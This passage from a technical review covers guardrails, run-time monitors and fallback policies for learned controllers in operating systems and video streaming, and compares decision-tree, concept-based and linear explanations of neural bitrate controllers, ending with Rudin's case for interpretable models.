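The design is meant to be more general than earlier protections such as Orca's reliance on CUBIC, which works only for congestion control. Saxena and colleagues argue that formal proofs don't remove the need for guardrails, because the real system may behave differently from the model used in the proof.

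### Getting guardrails into Linux

The plan is to compile each guardrail automatically into a monitor that runs inside the kernel, either as an ordinary kernel module or as a program in eBPF, the current form of BPF. Linux has had a subsystem for run-time checks since version 6.0. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), developers write the permitted sequences of events by hand, and the kernel responds to a violation by logging a message or by panicking, which stops the machine. Neither response suits a learned policy, because a log message leaves the bad policy running and stopping a server is far worse than a slow read.

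BPFence enforces security policies with eBPF programs. It separates the points in the kernel where a monitor can block an action from those where it can only observe one. The same distinction matters for learned policies, because a check that outputs are legal can block a bad allocation, whereas a check on read times can only record slow reads after they happen.

Guardrails are part of the Learning-Directed Operating System project (LDOS), a collaboration between four American universities. The project's SIGOPS post describes an operating system that would monitor its learned policies, retrain them offline when they performed poorly and install the new versions without a reboot. Most of this is still only planned. Linux now lets developers plug in their own processor schedulers and cache policies, but according to the post, there is no unified way to replace an arbitrary policy, and doing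 so takes tedious code changes. The "replace" action was easy in LinnOS because switching off the model left a complete default policy in place.

### Microsoft's earlier safeguards

Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) provide much better measurements of run-time checks from an older system, *SOL*. It is a framework for agents, the small management programs that run on every server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The team counted 77 kinds of agent and judged that 35% could benefit from learning on the server itself. A model that learns there uses workloads that nobody has seen in advance, so engineers can't fully test it before it affects customers.

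SOL splits each agent into two loops. One loop collects data, trains the model and makes predictions, while the other takes the actions and keeps running even if the first is late or broken. The developer must supply functions that reject impossible data, test the model's recent accuracy, provide a safe default prediction and measure the agent's effect on customers. Each prediction has an expiry time. The developer also writes a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores the server. An engineer can call this function without knowing how the agent works.

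Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards by deliberately causing failures. One agent uses reinforcement learning to decide when to run processors above their normal speed, which helps some programs but wastes power on others. The researchers made its model always choose the top speed while the server ran a program limited by the disk. Power use rose by 268% without the check on the model and by 18% with it. When they instead delayed the model by 30 seconds just as a busy period ended, an agent that waited for the prediction used 36% more power. SOL's agent stopped waiting after 5 seconds, returned the processors to normal speed and used 3% more.

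When 5% of the input readings were impossible values, performance fell by 17% without a check, but did not fall when SOL discarded those readings. A simple range test was enough to detect them, because a processor can't complete more instructions per second than its clock allows.

The experiment with a memory agent shows why it helps to check the model as well as the results. The agent moves rarely used data to slower memory and should keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a workload designed to confuse it, the agent met that target 66% of the time with no safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the check on results, one drop in performance took several minutes to correct because the agent kept receiving bad predictions. The check on the model's accuracy prevented that drop. Wang and colleagues call the check on results a "lagging indicator" of harm.

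These tests used one server and failures that the safeguards were built to catch, so they don't show how SOL would handle a failure that its designers hadn't thought of. Saxena and colleagues object that SOL leaves too much work to developers and ties each check to a single agent, so it can't easily express a goal that several agents affect together, such as fair use of the processor. They make a good point about shared goals, but the extra work may be modest, since one existing agent grew only from 1,900 to 1,990 lines of code when Wang and colleagues rebuilt it with all the safeguards. Deciding what to check probably takes more effort than writing the code.

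### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A guardrail that waits for bad results has to let some happen. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect unreliable decisions earlier, using Pensieve as the learned policy and buffer-based control as the fallback. They compared three warning signs:

- recent throughput looks unlike the training data, according to a statistical model that learns the region where most training samples lie
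- five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, disagree about which bitrate to choose
- five networks that estimate future reward disagree about how well the stream will go.

Each detector waits for several warnings in a row before handing over control, so that one odd reading doesn't trigger the fallback.

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four artificial. When training and test conditions matched, Pensieve beat the fallback, and the versions with detectors came in between because they sometimes switched to the fallback when Pensieve would have done better. In the 30 combinations where conditions didn't match, plain Pensieve usually did worse than the fallback and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three detectors improved its average, median and worst results.

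The detector based on throughput had the best average and the best worst case. The detector based on disagreement about future reward had the highest peak scores, because it could keep using Pensieve in unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve handled well. The detector based on disagreement about bitrates was the least reliable, and its average was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies, which would make them disagree even in familiar conditions and require a loose alarm threshold. Since disagreement can be harmless, this is a reason for caution about the method that selects copies of Aurora by how closely they agree.

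The detectors took 0.5 to 4 milliseconds per decision. That is negligible for video, where decisions come seconds apart, but even the fastest detector took at least 80 times as long as a LinnOS prediction and longer than most reads. A storage system would need a much simpler check, such as comparing the average and range of recent inputs with those of the training data once a second. That would detect a lasting change in the workload but not a single unusual read.

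### Late alarms and false alarms

Saxena and colleagues give the example of a property that requires a storage model's accuracy to stay above 90% over a period of time. A guardrail that requires at least 900 of every 1,000 predictions to be right would permit 100 errors, all of which could affect one program. It would also accept a useless model that always predicts "fast", because on a drive where 1.5% of reads are slow, that model is 98.5% accurate.

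The guardrail also reacts late. Suppose the model normally makes errors on 3% of reads, and a change in the workload raises that to 50%. If the check runs after every read and covers the last 1,000, it fails once n reads have arrived since the change, where

0.03 × (1,000 − n) + 0.5 × n > 100

This gives n = 149, so the model makes about 75 errors before the guardrail acts. If the check runs only at the end of each block of 1,000 reads, the change can come 148 reads before the end of a block without breaking the rule. The guardrail then acts only at the end of the next block, after 1,148 reads and 574 errors. The recordings in Hao and colleagues' tests averaged roughly 25 to 3,250 reads a second, so that delay could last from a third of a second to 46 seconds.

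Shorter windows react faster but cause more false alarms. Take the 5% limit on false submits, calculated over the last second, and a healthy model with a true rate of 3%. With 25 reads a second, two false submits are enough to break the rule. If errors are independent, the chance of two or more is

1 − 0.97²⁵ − 25 × 0.03 × 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.17

On a quiet drive, the guardrail would therefore disable a healthy model within about six seconds on average, which can make the rule useless. It would almost never do so on a busy drive with 3,250 reads a second, so the same rule can be sensible there.

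Waiting for three bad seconds in a row, much as Rotman and colleagues' detectors do, would reduce the false alarms to about one every four minutes, but would delay the reaction by at least two seconds. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a drive's internal maintenance can slow several consecutive reads, so false alarms would be more common than estimated here.

### Switching back, and switching on purpose

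The LinnOS guardrail switches the model off and has no rule for switching it on again. A rule that restored the model when false submits fell below 5% would do so even if the model was still faulty, because a model that is off makes no predictions and its false-submit rate would fall to zero. The guardrail would then disable the faulty model again a second later.

A better design keeps the model predicting in the background while the fallback makes the decisions. SOL does this, so a model can recover after a period of poor predictions. In LinnOS, this design would also make both kinds of error measurable, because the kernel submits every read while the fallback is in control, and each prediction can be compared with the actual time. The operator could then require several minutes of good predictions before restoring the model.

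Unlike a congestion controller, LinnOS can switch safely from its model to the fallback, because each read is a separate decision and the model's earlier decisions have little effect on the fallback beyond the reads already waiting.

Guardrails can also conflict. For example, one might limit false submits and another revoked reads, with each triggering retraining when its limit is exceeded. Making the model more cautious satisfies the first limit but may break the second, and correcting that may break the first again. Saxena and colleagues list such loops as an open problem.

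A hostile program with permission to use a drive could also exploit the switch, even without access to the model. Large bursts of writes might force the drive into housekeeping just after the model had predicted fast reads. If enough of those reads were slow, the guardrail would disable the model for every program on the machine.

Saxena and colleagues warn that a malicious program could also trigger retraining repeatedly. Training LinnOS takes 15 to 20 minutes on ordinary processors, and the model learns from the live workload, so the training data would include the attacker's requests. Limiting how often retraining can run would limit the processor time it uses, but an attacker could reach that limit just before a real change in the workload made retraining necessary.

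## Explaining a neural streaming controller with decision trees and concepts

A guardrail can switch off a learned controller, but the operator may still not know why it misbehaved. An operator of Puffer might want to know why Gelato picks a medium bitrate when a viewer's buffer is half full but falling. Patel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Gelato, consider this question.

Gelato's weights contain the full explanation of its decisions, but in a form that nobody can read. Researchers therefore train a simpler model to imitate the network, a process called distillation, and study that model instead. The simpler model's fidelity is the share of decisions on which it agrees with the network. It can be a decision tree, which compares measurements with thresholds, or a concept-based model, which describes each state in phrases such as "rapidly depleting buffer" and adds up their influence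 on the decision.

### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. A small one for video might first check whether the buffer holds more than 5 seconds of video. If not, it picks 0.3 Mbps. Otherwise it checks whether recent throughput was above 2 Mbps, and picks 1.85 Mbps if so and 1.2 Mbps if not. Each comparison or final action is a node, and the final actions are called leaves. The usual algorithm for building a tree from examples, CART, finds the comparison that best separates the examples by action, uses it to split them into two groups, and repeats this within each group.

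The simplest way to copy a controller is to fit a tree to the network's recorded states and actions. But the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never reached. Suppose the buffer never fell below 5 seconds in the recordings. The tree picks one chunk that is too large, and the buffer drops to 2 seconds. No training example resembles this state, so the tree's next choice is little better than a guess and may cause a stall. If a tree matches 98% of the network's decisions and its errors are independent, it still has a 62% chance of differing from the network at least once in a 48-chunk video.

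VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama describe in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by training on the states that the tree itself reaches:

1. Run the current policy several times and record every state it reaches. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Find the action that the network would choose in each of these states, and add the results to those from earlier rounds.
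3. Draw a new sample from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action could be expensive.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, and go back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the best tree it has produced. The first two steps come from an older method called DAgger. Bastani and colleagues added the third, which gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

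where V(s) is the total future reward expected if the network stays in control, Q(s, a) is the same total if the next action is a and the network then takes over, and the minimum is over all possible actions.

In the earlier streaming example, the buffer held 5 seconds, the connection delivered 1.9 Mbps and the last chunk's bitrate was 1.85 Mbps. If we count only the reward for the next chunk, staying at 1.85 Mbps scores 1.85. The worst choice, 4.3 Mbps, stalls playback for four seconds and scores −15.6, so the weight is about 17.4. With 20 seconds in the buffer, no choice causes a stall. The worst choice is 0.3 Mbps, which scores −1.25, so the weight is 3.1. The first state would therefore appear in the sample between five and six times as often as the second.

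(Networks like Pensieve give a probability for each action, not an estimate of future reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q.)

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score at the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound on how much reward an imitation can lose with their weighting. The bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the imitation is accurate in the states that matter most. DAgger's bound can grow with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake may forfeit all later reward. But the proof for the weighting requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic supported by experiments.

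### What a tree makes provable

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because solvers can check them quickly. One experiment used a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in ordinary tests. They then used a solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there. If it does, the tree cannot lose, however long the game lasts.

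The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the problem to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one node at the top of the tree to override that action. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

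This proof covers a whole game, whereas most of the proofs about congestion controllers covered single decisions. It was possible partly because of the tree and partly because the game's rules are simple and fully known. Bastani and colleagues had no such model of Atari Pong, so they could only check input robustness there at five chosen states. Each check took under three seconds. A solver for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, though it was checking a separately trained network, not the one the tree had copied.

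Their third example was the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A tree with only three nodes got a perfect score, and the solver proved, using an approximation of the physics, that the tree kept the pole up for the first ten steps. But the network was not stable in the engineering sense of settling at the goal, and the tree distilled from it had the same fault. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to fit a new tree to a conventional controller already known to be stable.

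A proof about a tree also does not apply to the original network, which may act differently in the states that matter, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to run the tree. The network that Bastani and colleagues had copied for simplified Pong did not fail on the solver's counterexample, but they couldn't tell whether it would fail elsewhere.

### Metis and the bitrates Pensieve avoided

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a system that applies VIPER's method to Pensieve and to AuTO, which schedules data transfers in a data centre. Pensieve's tree could have as many as 1,000 leaves, so Metis prunes branches that add little accuracy for their size. With 200 leaves, the tree's average reward was within 0.6% of the neural network's. Resampling states by how much reward a wrong action could lose improved the tree's reward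 on 73% of the network traces, with a median gain of 1.5%.

The tree's first two layers depend on the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing hand-written rules treated as less important. In the original network, the previous bitrate passes through the same layers as the other inputs. Because of what the tree showed, Meng and colleagues added a direct connection from the previous bitrate to the output layer and retrained the network, which raised the average reward on test traces by 5.1%. This is good evidence that the tree had revealed something useful, although a direct connection from some other input might have helped too.

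They also looked at how often Pensieve chose each of its six bitrates. It rarely chose 1.2 or 2.85 Mbps, even though both are in the middle of the range. On a steady 3 Mbps link, where 2.85 Mbps is the best choice throughout, Pensieve chose it for 0.4% of chunks and otherwise moved between 1.85 and 4.3 Mbps. If it switched on every chunk without stalling, its average reward would be

(1.85 + 4.3) ÷ 2 − 2.45 = 0.625

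compared with 2.85 for the steady choice. Three older rules, including buffer-based control and RobustMPC, all settled on 2.85 Mbps.

Meng and colleagues think this pattern arose because training kept reinforcing four bitrates once Pensieve had found that they worked fairly well, and the other two dropped out. To correct this, they fitted a new tree to data in which the neglected bitrates appeared more often, about 1% of the time each. On mobile traces, this tree scored around 1% higher than the network on average. The correction didn't require retraining the network, and Metis takes less than 40 seconds to produce a tree.

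The fault could have been found without the tree, though. Other researchers had already reported that Pensieve neglects some bitrates, and anyone with a log of its decisions could count how often it chose each one. The tree added a list of examples that an engineer could rebalance, whereas with reinforcement learning the engineer could only adjust the reward and do another long training run.

Trees also reduce the overhead that practitioners complain about. Running Pensieve in a browser means downloading its neural network first, which added more than nine seconds to a page's loading time at 1.2 Mbps, compared with 60 milliseconds for the tree. For AuTO, replacing the network with a tree made decisions 27 times faster and reduced performance by less than 2%. Once an operator deploys such a tree as the controller, they no longer need it to explain the network.

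### Trustee and shortcuts in network security

Trustee, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present in *AI/ML for Network Security*, is meant for inspecting a model before deployment. It works with any model that can return an answer for a given input. Trustee fits a decision tree to a random sample of the data, typically 30%, and finds examples where the tree and the model disagree. It then adds the model's answers for those examples to the data and repeats the process about 50 times. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity to the model and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most examples.

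Trees fitted to different samples can differ, so Trustee repeats the whole procedure about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most with the others. In one test of 50 trees built without this last step, a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of decisions.

Unlike VIPER, Trustee never puts the tree in control, so the tree doesn't have to handle the results of its own mistakes. This is reasonable if people will only read the tree, but its fidelity then measures how well it matches the model on a fixed set of data, not how well it would stream a video.

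Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published uses of machine learning in networking, including Pensieve. Pensieve's decision tree had a fidelity of 0.99, and they listed a possible weakness on unfamiliar inputs. They gave more detail about the security models, which are traffic classifiers.

One was a neural network that detects whether traffic comes from a virtual private network (VPN), with a published accuracy close to 100%. Trustee reproduced all its answers on the test data with a tree of only three comparisons, each on a single byte near the start of the recording. Those bytes had nothing to do with VPNs, but most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position held different kinds of data in the two groups. The network appeared to have learned to detect this difference in how the traffic was recorded.

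Another model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), detected the Heartbleed attack almost perfectly. In the training data, the attacker never closed the connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each one, and the model detected none of them. A third model seemed to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic using a field that mostly depended on which machine sent the traffic. It detected none of the denial-of-service attacks in real traffic from a university campus.

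The usual tests had missed all of these serious faults. Trees are useful for suggesting what to investigate, but Jacobs and colleagues' follow-up tests show how misleading a tree with excellent fidelity can be.

They changed the three bytes in the VPN traffic to look like those in other traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. Instead, it labelled 95.6% of samples correctly, averaged over the two groups, the same as before. This fell to 55.5%, close to guessing, only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes. The network had many shortcuts available, and the tree had found just one set of them.

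The Heartbleed tree has a similar problem. It identifies the attack by the size of the server's largest reply, which hardly changed in the new attacks. The tree's rule would therefore have detected them, although the model did not. The timing of packets did change, but Jacobs and colleagues found a hint about it only when they removed reply size from the data and looked for the next most important feature.

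### Gelato's tree

Patel and colleagues applied Trustee to Gelato, using 4,000 states and actions from Puffer traces. The full tree had 195 nodes and a depth of 13, so a decision could take 13 comparisons. The pruned tree had a depth of 10 and either 61 or 65 nodes; the paper's text and a figure caption give different counts.

To answer the operator's question, Patel and colleagues followed the state with the half-full buffer through the pruned tree. The path combines thresholds on the buffer, the sizes of past chunks and the quality of upcoming ones, at several times. One threshold tests whether the past quality is at most 0.66, on a scale made for the neural network. They concluded that Gelato was responding to some trend in these measurements, but they couldn't tell from the path what the trend was.

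Trees of this kind are poor at showing trends because each comparison involves only one measurement. Checking whether the buffer is falling takes two, the current level and an earlier one. To check this to the nearest second over a range of 15 seconds, a tree needs roughly 15 thresholds for one measurement and matching ones for the other. If the tree also received the change in the buffer as an input, it would need only one comparison. Some of the complexity of Gelato's tree may therefore come from its inputs, and an engineer could reduce it by adding a few well-chosen differences and averages. Patel and colleagues did not test a tree with these added inputs.

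### Explanations in an operator's words

They instead built an explanation from 16 concepts, such as "volatile network throughput", "nearly full buffer" and "anticipation of network congestion". They used a language model to generate the list. Asking it directly for concepts did not work well, so they first had it summarise a survey of video streaming research and then asked for concepts based on the summary. An operator could add more concepts.

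The next step is to label states. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the list of concepts and the measurements for one state, and writes a short description of what is going on. A second model turns the description and the name of each concept into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. With each embedding scaled to length 1, the score for concept c in state x is

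score(x, c) = e(x) · e(c)

where e(x) is the embedding of the state's description, e(c) is that of the concept's name, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The system then sorts the scores into a few classes, which might correspond to low, medium and high.

Labelling every decision this way would be slow, so Patel and colleagues trained a small model to predict the classes from the numbers that Gelato computes internally before it picks a bitrate. A second model predicts Gelato's choice as a weighted sum of the first model's outputs, and a penalty on the weights encourages it to rely on few concepts. Gelato does not change, and after training the system no longer needs the language model.

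For the half-full buffer, the three main concepts behind the medium bitrate were "moderate network throughput", "network volatility needing switching" and "anticipation of network congestion". This explanation is much easier to read than a path through a tree. But an engineer might have guessed something like it without any tool, so its value depends on whether it is correct.

The system can also compare two actions. In the paper's scenario, the operator thinks Gelato is too cautious and wants to know which concepts would favour a higher bitrate. The main concept was "extreme network degradation", which is odd because a collapsing connection is normally a reason to lower the bitrate. Patel and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that Gelato needed more training on worsening connections. They labelled each training trace with the main concepts of its states and retrained Gelato on the traces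 where extreme degradation was prominent.

The retrained controller did significantly better on slow traces and about as well as before overall, but this doesn't show that the explanation was right. Earlier work on Gelato had found that difficult connections were too rare in its training data, so an engineer could have made much the same change without it, by selecting traces with low throughput. Patel and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two methods, or whether the new controller picks a higher bitrate in the state that prompted the question. It did slightly worse than the original in states where the buffer was draining quickly, which may well include that one.

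### What 98% agreement leaves out

On new Puffer traces, the concept model matched 98% of Gelato's decisions, and Trustee's tree matched 94%. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation can be both faithful and simple.

The comparison favours the concept model, because the tree started from raw measurements while the concept model started from numbers that Gelato's own network had already computed to choose a bitrate. Those numbers could be enough to predict the choice even if the concept names were meaningless. One test would be to shuffle the labels, attaching "nearly full buffer" and "volatile network throughput" to random states, and retrain the model. If fidelity stayed near 98%, it would be weak evidence that the concept names are meaningful. The paper reports no such test and no human check of GPT-4o's labels.

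Fidelity also depends on how many decisions are easy, and most probably are on Puffer's fast connections. Suppose Gelato picks the highest quality in 90% of decisions and both models always match those. The concept model's 98% fidelity would then mean that it matches 80% of the remaining decisions, while the tree's 94% would mean that it matches only 40%. The true proportions may be quite different, but without them an operator can't tell how well either model explains the hard decisions.

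A chunk on Puffer lasts about two seconds, so half an hour of viewing involves about 900 decisions, and at 98% fidelity the explanation would get about 18 of them wrong. Few streams on Puffer stall, so these errors could easily include most of the decisions that cause stalls without noticeably lowering fidelity.

Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of how agreement can mislead. In a simple version, a network walks left along a corridor for 99 steps and then goes through a door to collect a reward of 300. An imitation that always goes left has far higher fidelity than one that always goes right, because it agrees with the network until the last step. But it misses the door and earns nothing, while the imitation that always goes right collects a reward of just over 299 at the other end of the corridor.

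They also prove a result that suggests a better measure. For an imitation that takes action p(s) in state s, the reward lost compared with the network is exactly

T × average of [V(s) − Q(s, p(s))]

where T is the number of steps and the average is over the states that the imitation reaches when it is in control. A disagreement that makes no difference adds nothing to this total, while missing the door adds 300. Calculating it for Gelato would require running the tree or the concept model as a controller in a simulator, and a good estimate of future reward. Meng and colleagues did the practical equivalent when they streamed video with Pensieve's tree and compared the rewards.

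Even a perfect score on this measure would not prove that the imitation reaches its decisions in the same way as the network. The VPN tree matched every answer but still gave wrong predictions of what would happen when the bytes changed. To test an explanation, an operator has to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes too. If "moderate network throughput" really kept Gelato at a medium bitrate, then raising the recent throughput in its inputs, with matching download times, should make it choose a higher one. Patel and colleagues don't report such a test, although it would be easy to run.

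### Operators as the missing test

All these tests examined models, although explanations are meant to help people. None of the four papers measured whether operators understood a controller better or made better decisions with an explanation than without one. The operator in Patel and colleagues' study is hypothetical. Meng and colleagues interpreted their own trees and expect that operators could easily spot a wrong explanation because the explanations are concise. The VPN tree gives some reason to doubt this, because it was extremely concise and it still took an experiment to show how much it left out.

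Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their field needs carefully designed studies with network operators and security experts. Their results are the best evidence that explanations can help, because they used trees to find faults in published models. But they had built the tool, knew the network protocols well and had time to examine the raw recordings. An operator dealing with complaints about frozen video may have none of those advantages.

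A useful study could give two groups of operators the same faulty controller, showing one group explanations and the other ordinary graphs of throughput and buffer level. It could measure how many in each group found the fault, how long they took, and how well they predicted the controller's next decisions. Some of the explanations should be wrong, because a fluent phrase like "anticipation of network congestion" may lead operators to trust a decision they should check.

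## Facebook's video player: replacing a neural policy with a linear formula

An operator who doubts the explanation of a neural controller can run the simple model in place of the network. Engineers at Facebook did this with ABRL, a controller for adaptive bitrate selection described in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Like Pensieve, which had the same lead author, ABRL learned by trial and error in a simulator. For the live trial, the engineers used ABRL's neural network to find a formula with three coefficients, and this formula chose the video quality in Facebook's web player instead of the network.

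### The neural policy

Before each chunk, ABRL's network receives a forecast of throughput, the number of seconds of video in the buffer and the file size of each version of the next chunk. Some Facebook videos come in only two versions and others in many, so a network with a fixed list of outputs, like Pensieve's, would not fit them all. ABRL instead runs the same network once per version and gets a priority qᵢ for each. It turns the priorities into probabilities:

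pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) ÷ (exp(q₁) + exp(q₂) + …)

The simulator replayed more than 100,000 recordings of real playback sessions. These varied so much in speed and length that the network had trouble learning which of its choices were good. Suppose a session on a fast connection earns about 100 points whatever the controller does, and another session earns about 20. Every choice in the fast session looks excellent compared with the average of 60. Mao and colleagues therefore replayed each recording several times and compared each run only with the others on that recording. If one run earned 102 and another 98, the difference had to come from the choices. This method raised the final reward by about 12% and roughly halved its variation during training.

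The reward itself was also hard to set. Facebook wanted higher bitrates and fewer stalls than its existing hand-written rule delivered, but training needs a single number. ABRL's reward for a chunk is

w₁ × bitrate^p − w₂ × (stall time)^q − w₃ × (1 if there was a stall, otherwise 0)

and nobody knew in advance which values of the three weights and two exponents would beat the rule on both counts. Mao and colleagues searched for them with Bayesian optimisation, the method Genet uses to pick training conditions. They started with 64 random settings, then looked for ones that might improve quality without increasing stall time by more than 5%. Within three rounds, the search had found several settings that beat the existing rule on both measures in simulation. Far more settings improved quality than reduced stalls, so for the live test they chose from those that reduced stalls the most.

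### From a network to three coefficients

When Mao and colleagues plotted the trained policy's choices against throughput and buffer level, the boundaries between bitrates were nearly straight lines, evenly spaced over part of the range. That suggested a formula:

target = a × throughput + b × buffer + c

To fit it, they picked many random pairs of throughput and buffer level and recorded the network's probabilities for a set of evenly spaced chunk sizes. The average size, weighted by those probabilities, became the target for that pair. In terms of bitrate, if the network gave 1.2 Mbps a probability of 20% and 1.85 Mbps 80%, the target would be 1.72 Mbps. They then used ordinary least squares to find the a, b and c that best fit the targets. In use, the player calculates the target and picks the highest available bitrate below it.

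In simulation, the formula's average stall rate was 0.8% worse than the network's, and its video quality was 0.6% worse. At the 95th percentile, which reflects the sessions with the most stalling, the stall rate was 8.9% worse, but the paper's introduction mentions only the 0.8%. An operator who worries about bad hours more than averages should probably judge the formula by the 8.9%.

### Checking the formula by hand

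The paper doesn't give the fitted coefficients, so suppose they are

target = 0.7 × throughput + 0.1 × buffer − 0.5

with the target and throughput in Mbps and the buffer in seconds. If the forecast is 1.9 Mbps and the buffer holds 5 seconds, the target is 1.33 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.33 Mbps. With Pensieve's six bitrates, the player would pick 1.2 Mbps. With 15 seconds in the buffer, the target would be 2.33 and the player would pick 1.85.

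An engineer can prove that the formula is monotonic for every possible input by checking the sign of each coefficient. The forecast's coefficient, 0.7, is positive, so a higher forecast always raises the target, and a higher target never lowers the bitrate. The same is true of the buffer. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues needed a solver to check even a weaker version of monotonicity.

Input robustness takes one more line. If the forecast is wrong by up to 0.2 Mbps and the buffer reading by up to half a second, the target moves by at most

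0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19 Mbps

The closest two of Pensieve's bitrates are 0.45 Mbps apart, so such errors can change the choice by one level at most.

An engineer can also find faults this way. A four-second chunk at bitrate R takes 4R ÷ throughput seconds to download, so it arrives before the buffer runs out only if

R ≤ throughput × buffer ÷ 4

On a 5 Mbps connection with 2 seconds in the buffer, that limit is 2.5 Mbps. But the formula's target is 3.2 Mbps, so the player picks 2.85 Mbps and the video stalls for 0.28 seconds. Changing the coefficients can't fully solve this problem, because the limit multiplies the two inputs and a linear formula can only add them. This may partly explain why ABRL's formula lost most in the sessions with the most stalling. An engineer can easily fix this by capping the target at throughput × buffer ÷ 4. The rule stays monotonic because the cap also rises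 with both inputs.

The formula is only as easy to interpret as its inputs. ABRL gets its throughput forecast from a separate Facebook module, and if that forecast is wrong, inspecting a, b and c won't explain the error.

### The live test

Mao and colleagues spent a week comparing the linear formula with Facebook's existing hand-written rule in more than 30 million playback sessions worldwide.

| Measure | All sessions | Connections below 0.5 Mbps |
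|---|---|---|
| Average bitrate | 1.6% higher | 5.9% higher |
| Stalls | 0.4% lower | 2.4% lower |
| Time spent watching | 0.2% higher | not reported |

The paper charts 95% and 99% confidence intervals without giving their values. The 99% interval for the change in bitrate was above zero on every day of the week. For stalls, the paper reports only that the formula "rivals or outperforms" the old rule each day. Yan and colleagues cited this Facebook test as finding no change in stall time beyond the noise, so the safest conclusion is that the formula raised bitrates without noticeably increasing stalls.

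These gains are much smaller than the 12% to 25% claimed for Pensieve. Mao and colleagues point out that people watching Facebook in a web browser mostly have good connections and that the old rule was already carefully tuned.

The neural network might have done better than the formula with real viewers, but nobody ran it live. If its advantage in simulation had carried over, by a rough estimate it would have reduced stalls by 1.2%, compared with the formula's 0.4%, and raised quality by 2.2%, compared with 1.6%. However, advantages in simulators have often failed to carry over.

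### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one should be the normal practice. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model obeys constraints on its form that make it useful to people, such as having few terms or an output that always rises with a certain input. Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the field.

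She first argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. By this standard, ABRL's formula would have been a flawed explanation of the network, especially in the worst sessions. Because the formula is itself the controller, it describes the controller's decisions exactly.

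An explanation can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The tree that copied the VPN classifier had a similar problem.

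Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity, though she makes this claim mainly about structured data, meaning tables of measurements that are meaningful in themselves. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did.

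Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), requiring deployers to prove that no such model exists would probably rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform. Choosing a video bitrate is not a high-stakes decision, but Rudin also has in mind models that people need to troubleshoot, which include controllers.

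### Why a good simple model might exist

Rudin's technical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. She argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. A model f belongs to the Rashomon set if

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

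where L is the average loss on the training data and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and θ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time belongs. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are good, and 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple models are spread among the rest as though someone had drawn them at random, the chance that none of them is good is about

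0.99⁵²⁶ ≈ 0.005

so a good simple model almost certainly exists. In general, with m simple models, the chance of finding none is at most ε when

Rashomon ratio ≥ 1 − ε^(1/m)

For 1,000 simple models and ε = 0.005, this requires about 0.53% of all models to be good. (The paper's table of examples for this formula lists a ratio about 100,000 times smaller, which can't be right.)

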